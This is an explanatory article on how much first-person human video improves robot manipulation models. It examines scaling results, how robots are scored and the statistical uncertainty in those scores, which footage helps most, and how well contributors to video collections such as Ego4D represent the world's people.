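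The robot looks at a cup, receives the instruction and predicts a short sequence of wrist movements and finger angles. Its controller converts the wrist movements into movements of the arm's joints. The hand may reach the right place in the right shape and still drop the cup, because the contributor's video did not record how hard she squeezed or how slippery the cup was.

If the cup starts to slip, the next camera image may show it in time for the robot to tighten its grip. Human footage could teach the model how to respond, but only if it shows people nearly dropping things. EgoVerse's rule against corrective movements will leave few such moments in its videos.

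## Does more footage make robots better?

In 2026, the developers of five robot models trained each model on different amounts of human video and compared how well the robots performed. In all five cases, more video improved the average result. The gains ranged from 14 to 41 percentage points, but the robots, tasks and scoring differed too much to conclude that a bigger gain meant better use of the video.

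GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 provides one of the cleanest comparisons because Angyuan Ma and colleagues trained one version without human video and four with between 1,958 and 7,831 hours of it. All five versions had the same 346 hours of robot data and 77 hours of simulation, the same number of training steps and the same post-training. A robot with dexterous hands then tried four tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, 20 times each.

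Zheng and colleagues pretrained EgoScale on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They skipped the mid-training stage, which uses matched demonstrations, to isolate the effect of the video. For each amount, they trained two models from different random starting points and usually gave each model ten attempts at each of five tasks.

*JoyAI-RA 0.5*, by researchers at JD.com, reports two experiments. The first varied the video used to train the policy, and the second varied only the video used to train its world model, the part that predicts how a scene will change. The researchers tested every version in familiar conditions and with new objects, positions, backgrounds or lighting.

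Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian company whose robots already work in hotels and laundromats, tested by far the widest range of dataset sizes. It trained versions of its world-action model, Dyna-2, on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of footage with the same mix of sources, according to a summary of its technical report on the website gmagazine. Each version then learned 14 tasks from at most ten hours of robot data per task.

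Nvidia released GR00T 2 on 9 November. 易 reports that Nvidia trained it on more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video, along with teleoperation data and demonstrations from hand-held grippers, and tested it on 72 tasks.

| Model and robot | Human video (hours) | Held fixed | Robot tests | Average score, least to most video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.6, dexterous hands | 0 to 7,831 | Robot and simulation data, training steps, post-training | 4 tasks, 20 trials each | 69.4% to 87.5% |
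| EgoScale, Galaxea R1 Pro with Sharpa hands | 1,000 to 20,000 | Post-training | 5 tasks, usually 20 trials each | 30% to 71% |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 policy, AgiBot G1 | About 2,000 to 20,000 | World model, post-training | 8 tasks, 20 familiar and 10 new trials each | Familiar: 47.8 to 85.6; new: 37.6 to 60.2 |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 world model, AgiBot G1 | About 5,300 to 53,000 | Robot data, later training | Familiar and new conditions | Familiar: 83.1 to 97.5; new: 56.9 to 72.4 |
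| Dyna-2, three kinds of robot | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Mix of sources, post-training | 14 tasks | 20% to 53% |
| GR00T 2 | 0 to over 400,000 | Not given by 易 | 72 tasks | 50% to 70% |

### Progress is not success

Most of these scores include partial credit. EgoScale's robot earns 0.1 for grasping a bottle, 0.5 for turning the cap at least three times, 0.2 for taking the cap off and 0.2 for putting it on the table. A robot that turns the cap three times and then gets stuck scores 0.6, even though the bottle is still closed. JD.com's scores also measure completed steps, so 97.5 doesn't mean that 97.5% of attempts succeeded.

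Partial credit is useful in research because it can show improvement before a robot completes any task, but a customer would care more about complete successes. Angyuan Ma and colleagues report both measures combined across all four tasks. With the full 7,831 hours of human video, their robot averaged 87.5% progress and completed 65% of its attempts. Without human video, it completed 50%.

Those percentages represent 52 and 40 successes out of 80 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gain is about 15 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or close to 30 points. The evidence for a gain is somewhat stronger than this one comparison, because both measures rose each time more human video was added, and the first quarter of the video helped substantially.

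### Fitting a scaling law by hand

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on or the computing power used to train it. Developers of language models use such formulas to estimate what a larger training run will achieve. In one simple form, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points to the model's score.

Dyna-2's four scores are enough to fit one by hand. They rise by 33 points over three tenfold increases, or 11 points each, which gives

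score = 20 + 11 × log₁₀(hours ÷ 1,000).

The logarithm counts the tenfold increases, so it is 0 at 1,000 hours, 1 at 10,000 and 3 at a million.

| Hours of video | Score from the formula | Actual score | Actual score without the lockbox task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | About 22% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 28% | About 30% |
| 100,000 | 42% | 45% | About 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 53% | About 50% |

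The formula misses each of the two middle scores by only three points, but progress was less even than it implies. The three steps added 8, 17 and 8 points, and most of the last 8 came from one task, turning the key of a lockbox. The robot never managed this with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. If the average gives all 14 tasks equal weight, the lockbox accounts for 6.4 of those 8 points. The last column excludes that task. The other 13 gained only about two points on average from the final 900,000 hours.

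This is hard to reconcile with Dyna Robotics' claim that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. The company's press release also highlights a rise from 20% to 80–90% on precise manufacturing tasks, but the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that this figure comes from one task.

The lockbox result may still be important, because some skills might need a large amount of video before a robot can perform them at all. If so, robots could make a similar jump on other tasks with more footage. A straight line through four averages can't predict whether or when that will happen.

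Extending the line beyond a million hours is risky for other reasons too. The line reaches 64% at ten million hours, Dyna Robotics' next target, and passes 100% at about 19 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line has to bend before then, but the four scores don't show where. On one task, fetching a drink, Dyna-2 scored 83% with both 100,000 hours and a million. New footage may also repeat footage the model was trained on.

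In JD.com's results, the later hours of video helped much less in new conditions than the earlier ones. When its researchers increased the world model's video from 10% to 25% of their collection, the score in new conditions rose by 10.8 points. Going from 25% to 100% added only 4.7 points, even though it was a fourfold increase rather than a two-and-a-half-fold one. The researchers see no sign of a plateau, and every increase did help.

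Even if Dyna-2's trend continued, each additional point would keep getting more expensive. The first 8-point step took 9,000 additional hours of video, and the last took 900,000. The next tenfold increase would take nine million more. That would cost roughly $135 million to $400 million at Chinese vendors' prices of $15 to $44 an hour, and would add perhaps 11 points on these tasks.

### Errors on recordings

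Robot trials are slow and expensive, so developers also measure offline error, which doesn't require running a robot. They show the model a recording that it didn't train on, have it predict the next movements, and calculate how far the prediction is from what happened.

Zheng and colleagues found that EgoScale's offline error on human video fell steadily as they added data:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D).

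The paper describes D as the number of hours, but with D = 20,000 the formula gives a negative squared error, which is impossible. The formula works if D counts thousands of hours, giving an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and about 0.015 at 20,000. The fit is almost perfect over that range, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the formula reaches zero error at about three million hours and no real model will predict people's movements perfectly.

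The researchers also found that versions with lower offline error made more progress on the robot, and they treat the error as a good indicator of performance. That is reasonable for choosing between versions of one model. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures improved as the amount of video grew, and any two measures that improve with more video will be strongly correlated across five versions.

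Dyna-2 shows that a model's offline error can be only loosely connected to the robot's success. Before giving the model any robot data, the company measured the model's offline error on recordings of 39 robot tasks. It fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage, about 15%. The actual reductions for the three increases were 3%, 29% and 6%. The 6% reduction came with the increase to a million hours, when the robot went from never opening the lockbox to opening it nine times out of ten. A slightly better prediction at the moment the key turns could explain that improvement, but it would barely change an average over 39 tasks.

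The two measures can also support different decisions about what footage to buy. Dyna Robotics kept the amount of video with movement labels at 50,000 hours and added another 50,000 hours without labels. The offline error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, which suggests that unlabelled video is very useful. In GigaWorld's case, unlabelled video did little for the progress score and added only two successes in 80 attempts on a real robot. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Dyna-2 already had a large amount of labelled human video and the GigaWorld version had none. Still, a company deciding whether to pay for hand tracking would learn more from the robot test.

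### Is human video better than robot data?

Adding human video to a fixed amount of robot data shows whether the video helps, but not whether the same number of hours of robot data would have helped more. Juncheng Ma and colleagues designed HumanScale to answer that. They pretrained one world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another on up to 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. They then post-trained both models in the same way, with 100 demonstrations of each of 15 tasks on an AgiBot robot.

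The researchers measured offline error on two kinds of robot recordings. "Seen" recordings showed the 15 post-training tasks with different objects, and "unseen" recordings showed 25 tasks that were not in post-training.

| Pretraining | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (calculated from the reported percentages) | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
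| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

More robot data kept improving results on seen tasks, and at 5,000 hours it was nearly as good as human video. But on unseen tasks the error stayed near 0.025 whether the model had 100 hours or 5,000, only slightly better than with no pretraining. More human video kept reducing that error, which ended about 20% lower than with robot data. Even 100 hours of human video did better on unseen tasks than 5,000 hours of robot data.

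The comparison keeps hours, the model and everything after pretraining equal, but the 100-hour human set has about 45,000 demonstrations and the robot set about 8,000, because robots move slowly and often stand idle between movements. This leaves open the scientific question of whether human video did better only because it contained more examples. A buyer who pays by the hour may not mind, since the price includes the extra demonstrations.

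Variety is a better explanation than the number of demonstrations for why human video led to lower error on unseen tasks. Robot data comes largely from laboratories with a limited set of scripted tasks, while the human video shows homes, workshops, kitchens and outdoor work. If robots produced demonstrations at the same rate throughout, 5,000 hours of robot data would contain about 400,000 of them, nine times as many as the 100 hours of human video, yet the error was still higher with the robot data.

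The design may have favoured human video. Juncheng Ma and colleagues removed tasks that overlapped with the test tasks from the robot pretraining data, so that the model couldn't simply remember them. They describe no such step for the human video, which could easily include people doing some of the 25 "unseen" tasks. Including such tasks is a real advantage of broad footage, but it means the test was harder for the robot data.

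The paper's most impressive figures come from trials that didn't compare human video with robot data. On a real AgiBot robot, pretraining on human video raised the average success rate across three tasks from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects, and from 0% to 90% with new ones. The abstract presents these gains beside the claim that human video can beat robot data, but the baseline in these trials was Wan 2.2, a general video model with no robot pretraining. HumanScale is therefore good evidence that pretraining on human video is much better than no such pretraining on a real robot, and that it beats robot data on recordings of new tasks. Whether it also beats robot data on a real robot is still unknown. The researchers call their results preliminary and are repeating the comparison between human video and robot data with vision-language-action models.

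### How much robot data is still necessary?

All of these robots were trained on some robot data before they were tested. Dyna-2 used none in pretraining but up to ten hours per task afterwards. How much robot data a developer needs depends on what the robot has to do.

In EgoScale's most demanding test, the robot had one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 demonstrations by people at a matching table. For unscrewing bottles, each of three bottles had its own set of demonstrations. The full model, trained on human video and then on matched demonstrations in a mid-training stage, folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed the bottles in 55%. Versions that skipped either stage failed. When the robot had 20 to 100 demonstrations of each task, human video alone produced a large improvement and beat the matched demonstrations alone on most tasks. The matched stage therefore matters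 most when a developer has almost no robot data for the task.

In experiments by Kareer and colleagues, a robot could pick up skills from human video only after its model had pretrained on data from a wide enough range of robots, tasks and scenes. With less diverse robot pretraining, adding human video did little. These results suggest that a company can't replace its robot data with human video, because the model needs the robot data to make use of the video.

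In the GigaWorld experiments, however, Angyuan Ma and colleagues left the 346 hours of real-robot data out of pretraining but kept the human video with its movement labels, and the robot succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, compared with 52 when that data was included. HumanScale and Dyna-2 also benefited from human video without any robot data in pretraining.

These results can be consistent. Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot can do something that only people have demonstrated. In the GigaWorld, HumanScale and Dyna-2 experiments, the model received robot demonstrations of each job before the trials, so it didn't have to learn to control the robot from human video alone. GigaWorld also converted hand movements into robot joint angles, which left the model less of that translation to learn.

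Human video can also reduce how much robot data a developer needs for a new job. The GigaWorld robot made 65.3% progress with a quarter of the usual demonstrations, slightly more than the vision-language-action model π0.5 made with all of them. Some of that advantage may come from GigaWorld's different design, since a version pretrained on human video without movement labels also did better than π0.5.

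### Results outside the laboratory

Developers choose the tasks for testing their robots and usually run and score the trials themselves, as Dyna Robotics did for Dyna-2. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* notes that the company has not released the model, its code or its data. However, 27 of the 39 tasks in the company's offline test come from a public dataset, so other researchers could repeat part of that test with their own models.

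The company also tested Dyna-2 at customers' premises that the model had never seen. Staff there, who had not worked on the model, judged whether each result met their production standard. Dyna-2 passed 87% of the time and its predecessor, Dyna-1, passed 46%, although both had passed nearly every time in the company's own building. The two models also have different designs, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of more footage. The results do show how far a robot's performance can drop outside the laboratory, which matters for every score in the table of experiments above.

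Figure reports a sixfold gain in its robots' success at household chores. This is hard to interpret without the starting success rate, the number of homes and attempts, and the definition of a finished chore. A rise from 15% to 90% would make the robot useful, but a rise from 2% to 12% would not. Attributing the gain to contributors' videos would also require a comparison like GigaWorld's, between two versions of Helix that differ only in whether they trained on the footage. Otherwise, the improvement could come from a better model, more robot data or new hardware.

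## Which parts of a skill carry over, and what footage helps most?

To lift a cup, a robot has to bring its wrist to the right place, turn it and close its fingers. Yuan and colleagues designed EgoStudy to find out which of these movements a model predicts better after training on more human video. They trained a VLA and a WAM on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of their 1,850 hours of curated footage. The robot data stayed the same: 273 hours from a real two-armed robot with dexterous hands and 81 hours from simulated kitchens.

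Human video supplied 75% of the training examples in every version, so the 1% models trained on the same 18 hours repeatedly. Because the amount of training never changed, the experiment measures the value of fresh footage. Each model then predicted movements in robot recordings it had not trained on.

| Change in squared error, from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
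| Wrist position, simulation | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Wrist rotation | No consistent fall | No consistent fall |
| Fingertips | No consistent fall | No consistent fall |

Squared errors make the improvement look larger than it is. A 20% fall in squared error means the typical miss shrank by about 11%. In simulation, it shrank by only 5 to 8%.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that tracking errors explain part of the difference between wrists and fingers. A one-centimetre error hardly matters when a hand travels 30 cm across a table, but it can put a fingertip on the wrong side of a handle. A robot hand may also need to move its fingers differently from a human hand to keep hold of the same object. The researchers haven't tested either explanation.

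In EgoScale, robots gripped tools better when their models had learned finger motion as well as wrist motion from human video. Both findings could be right, since some finger data may help a great deal while further hours add little. EgoScale also used eleven times as much video.

More footage improved the VLA's predictions more than the WAM's, although the WAM's errors were generally smaller. The WAM also depended heavily on its underlying video model. With a smaller video model, it benefited little from additional footage. Doubling the size of the VLA's vision-language model made little difference.

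### From smaller errors to finished tasks

The researchers also post-trained the models for a simulated robot, which attempted 24 tasks ten times each. The VLA succeeded in 38.3% of its 240 attempts with 1% of the human video and 43.8% with all of it, a gain of 13 successes. The WAM went from 39.6% to 45.4%, a gain of 14.

Chance alone could produce gains of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of attempts for each version, the standard error of the difference is

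√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the VLA, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 8.8 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of 14. The WAM's margin is the same size. Averaging the two gains gives 5.6 points with a margin of 6.2, which still doesn't quite rule out zero.

The calculation treats all attempts as independent. The true margin may be a little smaller because every version attempted the same tasks, or larger because retraining a model from a different random start would change its score. The additional video probably helped, since both models improved and their prediction errors fell. But the researchers would need more than 600 attempts per version just to shrink the margin to the size of the VLA's gain.

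### What the camera misses

Huxiu's article about Zhang uses her sewing as an example of work that a robot might watch for thousands of hours and still be unable to do. Zhang feels when the cloth is misaligned or the stitches are drifting and adjusts her pressure, but her camera can't record what she feels.

If the upper layer of a seam starts to slip, Zhang feels it and presses slightly harder, and the cloth goes through straight. A successful correction like this is almost invisible on video, so an expert's video may contain less evidence of this skill than a beginner's. A sharp close-up might show the cloth puckering, but fingers often cover the spot where it slips.

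Robots have trouble with jobs that require precise contact. *Ego Guidance* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University, Ant Group and other institutions, tested a two-armed robot with simple grippers and a model trained on both robot data and human video. The robot moved a cucumber between plates in nine of ten attempts and put a flower in a vase in eight. It loaded a toaster only twice, uncapped a bottle once and never hung a cup on a rack.

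Human video can't fully explain these poor results, because π0.5, a model pretrained on a large amount of robot data, did almost as badly on the same three tasks. A model can still learn such tasks when the human video lacks touch data. Dyna-2 learned to turn a key in a lockbox after training on robot demonstrations as well.

The wrist cameras and touch sensors that some vendors now use could supply part of the missing information. However, a glove full of sensors might dull the wearer's own sense of touch, which she relies on, and a robot would probably need its own touch sensors to use the readings. Yuan and colleagues trained on images, captions and hand positions, so we can't tell from their results how much touch data would add.

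### Learning where to look

A head camera records where its wearer looks. Head movement was a nuisance for the researchers who used Ego4D to predict hand positions, but *ActiveScale* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a robot to look around.

The robot has two arms for working and a third that carries a camera. Its model is π0.5 with additional training on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings. From the human clips, the model learned to predict the movement of both the camera and the wrists. It also received three earlier images alongside the current one and had to estimate the camera's position for each, which helped it relate views from different angles.

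The robot then tried five tasks that required it to search for something, such as a bottle in a backpack or an object under a table. It succeeded in 70% of 100 attempts, compared with 30% for ordinary π0.5 after the same 150 demonstrations per task. When the object was under the table, π0.5 sometimes never began to reach for it.

A 40-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but it reflects the whole system. To isolate the effect of the human and robot recordings, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their model without them. The recordings improved results overall, but the gain varied by task. When the robot had to put a vegetable in a pot and cover it, the recordings helped it get further through the task but not finish it more often. Half of the training examples at that stage came from robots, so this comparison doesn't show how much people's head movements contributed.

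### When the robot can't move like a person

The embodiment gap can make human footage harmful. Punamiya and colleagues trained three robots on human and robot demonstrations together. Human footage usually helped, by up to 30%, but it made one robot worse at packing groceries. The people in the videos opened the bag with both hands before putting anything in. That robot's arms were mounted on the sides of a shoulder-like frame, and its operators had it hold the bag open with one gripper while the other put the food in. The researchers think the model learned two conflicting methods.

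People also move faster than teleoperated robots, so Punamiya and colleagues matched one second of human movement with one and a half seconds of robot movement.

For robots with simple grippers, *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a human hand as an imaginary gripper that the robot can copy. The imaginary gripper sits halfway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and its opening is the distance between them. This works well for a pinch but leaves out most of what the other fingers do, including any help they give Zhang in guiding the cloth.

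Human demonstrations can still teach a robot about objects and places that its own data doesn't include. Sun and colleagues trained a robot to put things in a basket. It succeeded 60% of the time under familiar conditions, 10% with new objects and 0% in new surroundings. Adding demonstrations by people using the new objects raised success with those objects to 60%, and adding demonstrations in the new surroundings raised success there to 20%. All these figures are multiples of ten, which suggests the researchers ran few trials.

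They also tested how much robot data such footage could replace. With 500 human demonstrations of folding a cloth, 100 robot demonstrations were enough for 80% success in familiar conditions. Twenty were too few unless the model had also trained on a broad collection of human video and about 90 hours of robot data from other tasks.

*Ego Guidance* and Ego4WAM both include robot data in training, but *HumanEgo* (2026) recommends doing without teleoperation. It tested different ways of dividing 30 minutes of demonstrations between people and a robot. Robot demonstrations alone gave a 65% success rate, and human video alone gave 95%. Replacing a quarter of the human video with teleoperation lowered the rate to 90%.

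HumanEgo's human recordings had smoother movements and almost no idle time. But they were clean videos made for the robot's task, and the researchers designed the policy to ignore differences between human and robot bodies. The result may not apply to a phone video of someone tidying a kitchen.

### What makes an hour useful?

*Ego Guidance* found that unfiltered video could be worse than none. It compared versions of a model trained on 230 hours of robot data, with and without Ego4D footage. From the footage, the model learned to predict, given a single image, what the camera would see about half a second later. The researchers then post-trained both versions and tested them in a simulator with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds, object positions and other changes.

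With raw Ego4D video, the model did worse than with robot data alone. The researchers then cut the video into five-second clips and applied two filters:

| Video used | Hours | Result compared with robot data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Ego4D | 3,976 | Worse |
| Clips with a steady camera | 1,893 | About the same or slightly better |
| Steady clips with a visible hand | 975 | Better after longer post-training |

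A likely reason is that when the wearer's head turns quickly, the next view depends mostly on the turn, so the model learns little about what hands do to objects. The raw version also included plenty of steady video with no hands in it, such as someone watching television.

A clip could pass the hand filter if software found a hand in just a tenth of its sampled frames, with no long gaps between sightings. Stricter filters brought no further benefit. A platform that rejects every take in which a hand briefly leaves the picture may therefore be refusing to pay for useful footage, although a buyer who wants exact hand paths has more reason to be strict.

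Other projects use similar filters but try to save more of the footage. When only one hand is visible, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) keeps the clip and trains on that hand alone. It cuts idle time from both ends of a clip and discards the clip if less than 70% of what remains shows activity. *EgoForesight* (2026) also checks picture quality, hand visibility and camera movement before training.

Even clips with unusable hand tracking can help if they show clearly what happens to the objects. Sun and colleagues keep such clips and use them to train only the part of the model that predicts video. They pretrained a WAM on 15,000 hours of human video without hand labels, and its average success rate on simulated tasks rose from 3.2% to 9.5%. Skipping that stage and training on video and hand labels together, with about 90 hours of robot data, gave only 6.4%. Video-only pretraining followed by the joint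 training gave 10.8%. These rates are low, but the tasks are hard, and π0.5 reached only 6.9%.

### Captions and complete actions

A clip also has to match its description. Yuan and colleagues compared detailed captions with two-word ones that named only an action and an object. Detailed captions led to smaller wrist errors for both models, on real and simulated robot recordings, because they give the model more information about the movement.

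Clips that showed one complete action also worked better than long, uncut recordings, even when the recordings had detailed captions. A complete clip has a recognisable goal and shows the person reaching it. However, the researchers also filtered the clips, so cutting may explain only part of the improvement.

A buyer can improve footage after it arrives by cutting and describing it well. Contributors do not have to do anything differently, as long as their recordings show each action from beginning to end.

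The same researchers' test of mixed sources showed a much larger difference, though it may partly reflect different robot data. A model that learned human movement only from EgoDex, which shows only tabletop work, made wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as a model trained on a similar amount of video from several collections. The paper first says that the EgoDex model's training included robot demonstrations, then says that the mixed version "also retains robot demonstrations" and that the gap reflects differences in both the video and the robot data.

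Missing robot data would better explain such a large gap. Cutting the mixed video to 1% of its full amount raised the squared error on the real-robot recordings by only about a quarter, so it would be surprising if lack of variety alone made a single source with hundreds of hours do several times worse. Combining sources may still help, but this test can't show by how much.

### More places, more tasks or more people?

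The best real-robot evidence that variety helps comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations, using hand-held grippers instead of head cameras, and ran over 15,000 robot trials. They trained policies to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad, using demonstrations from up to 32 locations.

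Performance in unfamiliar places kept improving as the number of training places grew, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. The researchers recommend about 50 per place, with a different object in each place. Using this method, four people spent an afternoon collecting data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

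The researchers fitted a power law to their results and predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 combinations of place and object to score 0.99 out of 1, which is 37 times as many as they had. They haven't tested the prediction.

Experiments with egocentric video give a less consistent picture:

| Source | What varied | What stayed fixed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego Guidance* | Scenes, objects or types of interaction | 200,000 clips | Simulated robot | No consistent gain |
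| Sun and colleagues | 500 to 6,000 tasks | Average hours per task | Simulated robot | Better in new situations, less precise |
| Punamiya and colleagues | 1 to 16 scenes | The group of people | Predicting human movement | Smaller errors |
| Punamiya and colleagues | 1 to 16 people | 2 hours in one scene | Predicting human movement | Smaller errors with many people |

The *Ego Guidance* result doesn't necessarily contradict the gripper study. The *Ego Guidance* clips came from a collection covering 8,000 tasks, so even the less varied selections may have been quite varied. The gripper policies learned a single job, starting from a single place, and every new place gave them another example of that job. Adding hours did help in *Ego Guidance*, where success under unfamiliar conditions rose steadily as the researchers went from no human video to 1,500 hours.

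Sun and colleagues directly compared extra hours with extra tasks. They began with 1,000 hours covering the 500 most common tasks. Expanding to 4,000 hours of those same tasks raised the robot's score in new situations from 5.0 to 7.8. Expanding instead to 12,000 hours covering 6,000 tasks raised it to only 7.0 and made the robot less precise. The difference between 7.8 and 7.0 may be due to chance, but three times as much video brought no clear advantage.

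They recommend covering common tasks well before adding many rare ones. Mifeng's customers are doing the reverse, turning down additional videos of clothes folding and asking for plumbing and hairdressing. That makes sense for a company that wants a robot plumber or already has plenty of laundry footage, but it is a riskier way to improve a robot's general skills.

#### Does it matter who holds the cup?

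People differ in height, speed and habits, so a model trained on footage of only one person may learn that person's quirks. Punamiya and colleagues tested this by dividing two hours of footage from one scene among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, who either folded clothes or put cups on saucers. The model then predicted the movements of someone who was not in the training footage. Its errors fell with each increase in the number of people for folding clothes, but fell reliably only with larger groups for the cup task.

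The benefit also appeared when the researchers compared groups of 4, 8 and 12 people across eight scenes. They say each group's video totals eight hours, but the minutes they list for the 12-person group add up to six. If six hours is correct, the largest group did best with the least footage.

When both the person and the scene were new, footage from eight people worked better than footage from four for folding clothes, but slightly worse for the cup task. Adding scenes helped with both tasks. The researchers conclude that varying the scenes helps more reliably than varying the people.

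All of these tests measured how well a model predicted human movement, which the gripper study found to be a poor guide to robot performance. Punamiya and colleagues say that robot trials are still needed. Until someone runs them, a company that recruits thousands of contributors has better evidence for the value of filming in many different kitchens than for the value of recording many different ways of moving.

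## Whose lives and work does the footage show?

A collection of first-person video can represent the world's people, the places where robots will be sold, or the tasks and objects that robots will have to handle. Representing one of these well doesn't guarantee representing the others. Objectways films some of its household footage in Karur, southern India, on a floor fitted out like an Ikea-style three-bedroom house. When NPR visited, Rani N. was chopping onions in the kitchen there. Her videos may suit a client who wants footage of chopping, but they don't show an American cook or an Indian home.

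Robot makers have a commercial reason to care most about their future customers. One home robot on sale costs $20,000, more than 18 years' pay for Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur. Objectways' chief executive told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than human labour in India. His Indian clients want them for jobs that are hard to fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in remote areas and removing the stems from chillies. Footage collected to match this market would show many American kitchens and a few rubber plantations, but would leave out most people's lives and work.

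Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, who works at Objectways, uses plates to explain why it matters where footage is filmed. Many Indians eat from stainless steel plates, which survive a hard squeeze or a fall, while many Americans use ceramic ones. A robot that had learned to handle steel might grip a ceramic plate just as hard and smash it. For its American clients, Objectways therefore pays Americans to film their own housework.

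Ramaswamy offers the plates as an illustration and cites no experiment. The example is also an odd argument for video, which doesn't record grip force. American footage could still show a robot what ceramic plates look like, how people stack them and how gently they put them down.

### Who wore Ego4D's cameras?

Ego4D tries hardest of the large collections to represent the world's people, and it publishes the most about the people who took part. Grauman and colleagues have demographic data for 64% of the 931 camera wearers. Among the wearers with data, 45% were women and about one in six (96 people) were over 50.

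The site descriptions give no ages or sexes for participants at Facebook Reality Labs, Bristol or either Carnegie Mellon campus, who make up slightly more than a third of the total. These participants include the carpenters and mechanics in Pittsburgh, so the 45% figure probably leaves out many of the people who did skilled manual work.

Ego4D covers nine countries unevenly. About 41% of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. India supplied 18% of the hours, close to its share of the world's population, but 108 of the 138 participants there were from southern India and only five were from the west. Rwanda is the only African country in the collection. The 14 residents of Rwanda who reported their ethnicity make up 1.5% of the participants, while Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

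The place where a video was filmed doesn't always tell you whose habits it shows. All 66 participants in Saudi Arabia belonged to one university's community and filmed inside its compound. They came from 20 countries, and only three of them were born in Saudi Arabia. In Singapore, 26 of the 40 participants were Chinese citizens and 12 were Singaporean.

Grauman and colleagues acknowledge several biases. Most camera wearers lived in cities or college towns. Because of the pandemic, there is plenty of footage of cooking, cleaning and crafts but little of big public events. The people who described the videos worked at two sites in Africa, so the descriptions may also reflect word choices common there, even when the video shows a kitchen in Bristol.

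The paper's figures contain at least one contradiction, between two breakdowns of Facebook Reality Labs' participants by ethnicity. The first gives 11.9% as Asian, while the second lists 24 Native Americans (11.7%) and four South Asians.

### How many people do 12,000 contributors count as?

A headcount can mislead when a few people supply most of the video. The effective number corrects for this by giving the number of equally sized contributors that would be as diverse as the uneven mix. If pᵢ is contributor i's share of the hours, the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the hours are spread, is

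H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is e^H, the exponential of the entropy.

Suppose four people record 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the hours. The first adds −0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 0.250, to the entropy H. Each of the others adds about 0.230, so H is about 0.940 and the four contributors count as e^0.940, or about 2.6, people. If each had recorded a quarter of the hours, they would have counted as exactly four.

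HubEgo-100K has 12,227 contributors, but their effective number, which adjusts for unequal contributions, is only 5,666 because so many of them recorded very little. According to Amirian and colleagues, the median contributor supplied 21.3 minutes, and only 2,824 people supplied an hour or more. Nobody dominates the collection, since the most active person recorded 22.3 hours, or 0.22% of the total.

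The formula treats any two contributors as equally different. If all 12,227 were 30-year-old men from the same city, the effective number would still be 5,666. The release includes no demographic information that could rule this out. Researchers could use its contributor codes to test whether footage from more people helps, but not whether footage from older people does.

| Collection | People | Places | Published about the contributors |
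|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 931 | 74 locations in nine countries | Country of residence; age and sex for some; ethnicity, birthplace or nationality for most; no disability figures in the demographic sections |
| HubEgo-100K | 12,227 | 15,548 "environments" | No country, age, sex or disability |
| Egocentric-10K | 2,138 | 85 factories | No country, age, sex or disability |
| Index | Over 44,000 weekly users at launch | 116 environments per 1,000 hours | Number of countries only |

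Privacy is a good reason not to publish such details for each person. One code links all of a HubEgo contributor's videos, and adding an age and a town could make that person easy to recognise. Totals for the whole collection would carry much less risk. Hub Labs asks everyone who downloads the footage to name their country, but it doesn't say which countries the footage comes from.

Figure's country count for Index does not show how much video came from each country. The 108 countries at its launch were those where people had downloaded the app. If 90% of the video came from one country and the other 107 shared the rest equally, the mix would be equivalent to about 2.2 countries with equal shares. Ego4D's nine countries are equivalent to about six, based on each country's share of participants.

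#### Comparing places and tasks

HubEgo-100K has about 1,540 environments per 1,000 hours, while Index has 116. The difference may be smaller than it looks. Hub Labs counts each type of setting separately for each contributor, so two welders who share a workshop count as two environments. Figure doesn't define an environment.

The companies count tasks differently too. Index has 373 tasks per 1,000 hours, while HubEgo-100K has 56 task types in total, one of which covers everything a building and renovation crew does. Multiplying Index's figure by the size of the collection wouldn't give a reliable total, because people keep doing the same things. At its August upload rate, Index would have to gain about 16,000 new tasks a day, which is impossible to sustain.

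Amirian and colleagues list the number of workers in Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* as unreported, but the dataset page gives 2,138, about 25 per factory. The collection could suit factory robots well even if it contains no kitchens.

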